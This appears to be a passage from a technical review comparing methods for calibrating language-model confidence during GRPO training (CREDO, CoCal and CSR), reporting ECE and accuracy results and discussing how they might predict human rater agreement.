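Training minimises $(c-t)^2$, where $c$ is the model's confidence and $t$ is a smoothed target like DCPO's. Since $c$ is a smooth function of the weights, gradient descent can move it from 0.95 towards 0.7 even if the model has never produced 0.7. Learning is still slow when the model starts out almost certain, because the gradient contains the factor $c(1-c)$, which is then close to zero.

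GRPO still trains the text, with separate rewards for the answer and for a short analysis of what might be wrong with it. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was surprising, such as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9.

Over three runs with Qwen3-8B, CREDO averaged 75.2% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.103, better on both measures than the three methods in Fan and colleagues' row of the earlier table. On code, it reached 60.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.064. RLCR's ECE was nearly as low, at 0.075, but its accuracy was 55.3%.

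Single-run tests measured the effects of CREDO's parts separately. On mathematics, ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.241 without the squared-error loss. It rose to 0.262 when the researchers kept the two new tokens but trained them through a GRPO reward, and to 0.251 when they kept the squared-error loss but calculated the confidence from the probabilities of ordinary digits. Neither the new tokens nor the direct gradient from the squared-error loss was enough alone. The extra weight on surprising outcomes accounted for much of the gain in accuracy, which fell from 75.3% to 72.1% without it.

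CREDO also gives developers more choice of cut-offs. Its confidence took 372 distinct values on the mathematics tests and 932 on the code tests, compared with 22 and 10 for DCPO. On code, DCPO assigned its highest confidence value to half of all responses, so a platform using it could not single out the most certain 10%.

The extra computation is small because the confidence comes from the same pass that generates the response. But the developer needs access to the model's token scores, and the output is not strictly a stated confidence, though a program can show it to users.

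To predict human agreement, the developer would set $t$ to the rater's label or, better, to $\hat p$, and leave out the group average. The gradient for $c$ doesn't pass through GRPO's advantages, so dividing by the standard deviation can't push $c$ to the extremes. Fan and colleagues note that the method doesn't require right-or-wrong labels and suggest graded rewards as a next step, but they haven't tested such rewards.

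### A companion that learns from the same responses

Ni and colleagues' method, CoCal, leaves the main model's training unchanged and trains a small companion network to predict whether each response is correct. GRPO already produces many responses with known outcomes, and CoCal saves the main model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing them. The companion network takes the last token's hidden state and the average hidden state over the whole response as input. It trains on the saved outcomes in the order GRPO produced them, minimizing the squared error of its predictions.

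On five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, CoCal had an ECE of 0.096, compared with 0.105 for RLCR and 0.139 for DCPO. The main model kept its 63.8% accuracy because the companion doesn't affect its training. The difference in calibration was much larger on factual questions, which none of the models had been trained on. A version of CoCal that also used the group's success rate had an ECE of 0.104 on these questions, compared with 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO.

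Training the companion took about 15 seconds, and using it adds 0.2 milliseconds to a response that takes 0.37 seconds to generate. The researchers also trained an identical network on new responses from the finished model. Sampling those responses took 14 more hours on one GPU, and the network's ECE on mathematics was worse, at 0.120. One reason may be that responses from early in training contain more mistakes to learn from.

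CoCal needs access to hidden states, and it doesn't correct any number that the main model writes. If a user asks the main model how sure it is, the reply can be as overconfident as before.

No study compares CREDO with CoCal directly. The closest evidence is a single run in which Fan and colleagues added a separately trained confidence output to ordinary GRPO. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.106, close to CREDO's 0.094, but its ECE on code was 0.125, compared with CREDO's 0.052. A developer who can't risk changing the main model has good reason to start with a companion. CREDO may be worth the more complicated training if its accuracy gain holds elsewhere.

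To predict human agreement, the companion would learn from raters' labels instead of correctness. This could ease the labelling problem from the previous section, because the companion doesn't need a label for every response. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, a companion trained on responses from only the first ten training steps, about 20,000 in all, had an ECE of 0.090 on the model at step 40. A developer could therefore let an autorater supply GRPO's reward and ask people to judge only a sample of responses for the companion, though nobody appears to have tried this. The confidence would then predict what people accept rather than what the autorater accepts.

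If the task is only to forecast votes on two fixed answers, the companion could use the model's hidden states after the model has processed both answers, without the model generating a response. GRPO would then be useful only if written reasoning improved the forecast.

### Agreement among samples is not agreement among people

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), which measures confidence by how often the model's sampled answers have the same meaning. CSR rewards correct answers for agreeing with the other samples and incorrect answers for disagreeing with them.

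If raters' votes replaced correctness in this reward, the model's answers would not match the human split. On the basil item, a response that picks B earns the most on average when every other sample also picks B, just as a reward for the accepted answer is highest when the model always picks B. The model would then always agree with itself, and CSR would give a confidence of 1 on a question where three people in ten disagree. To match people, the model would have to pick A on 30% of tries, which this reward discourages.
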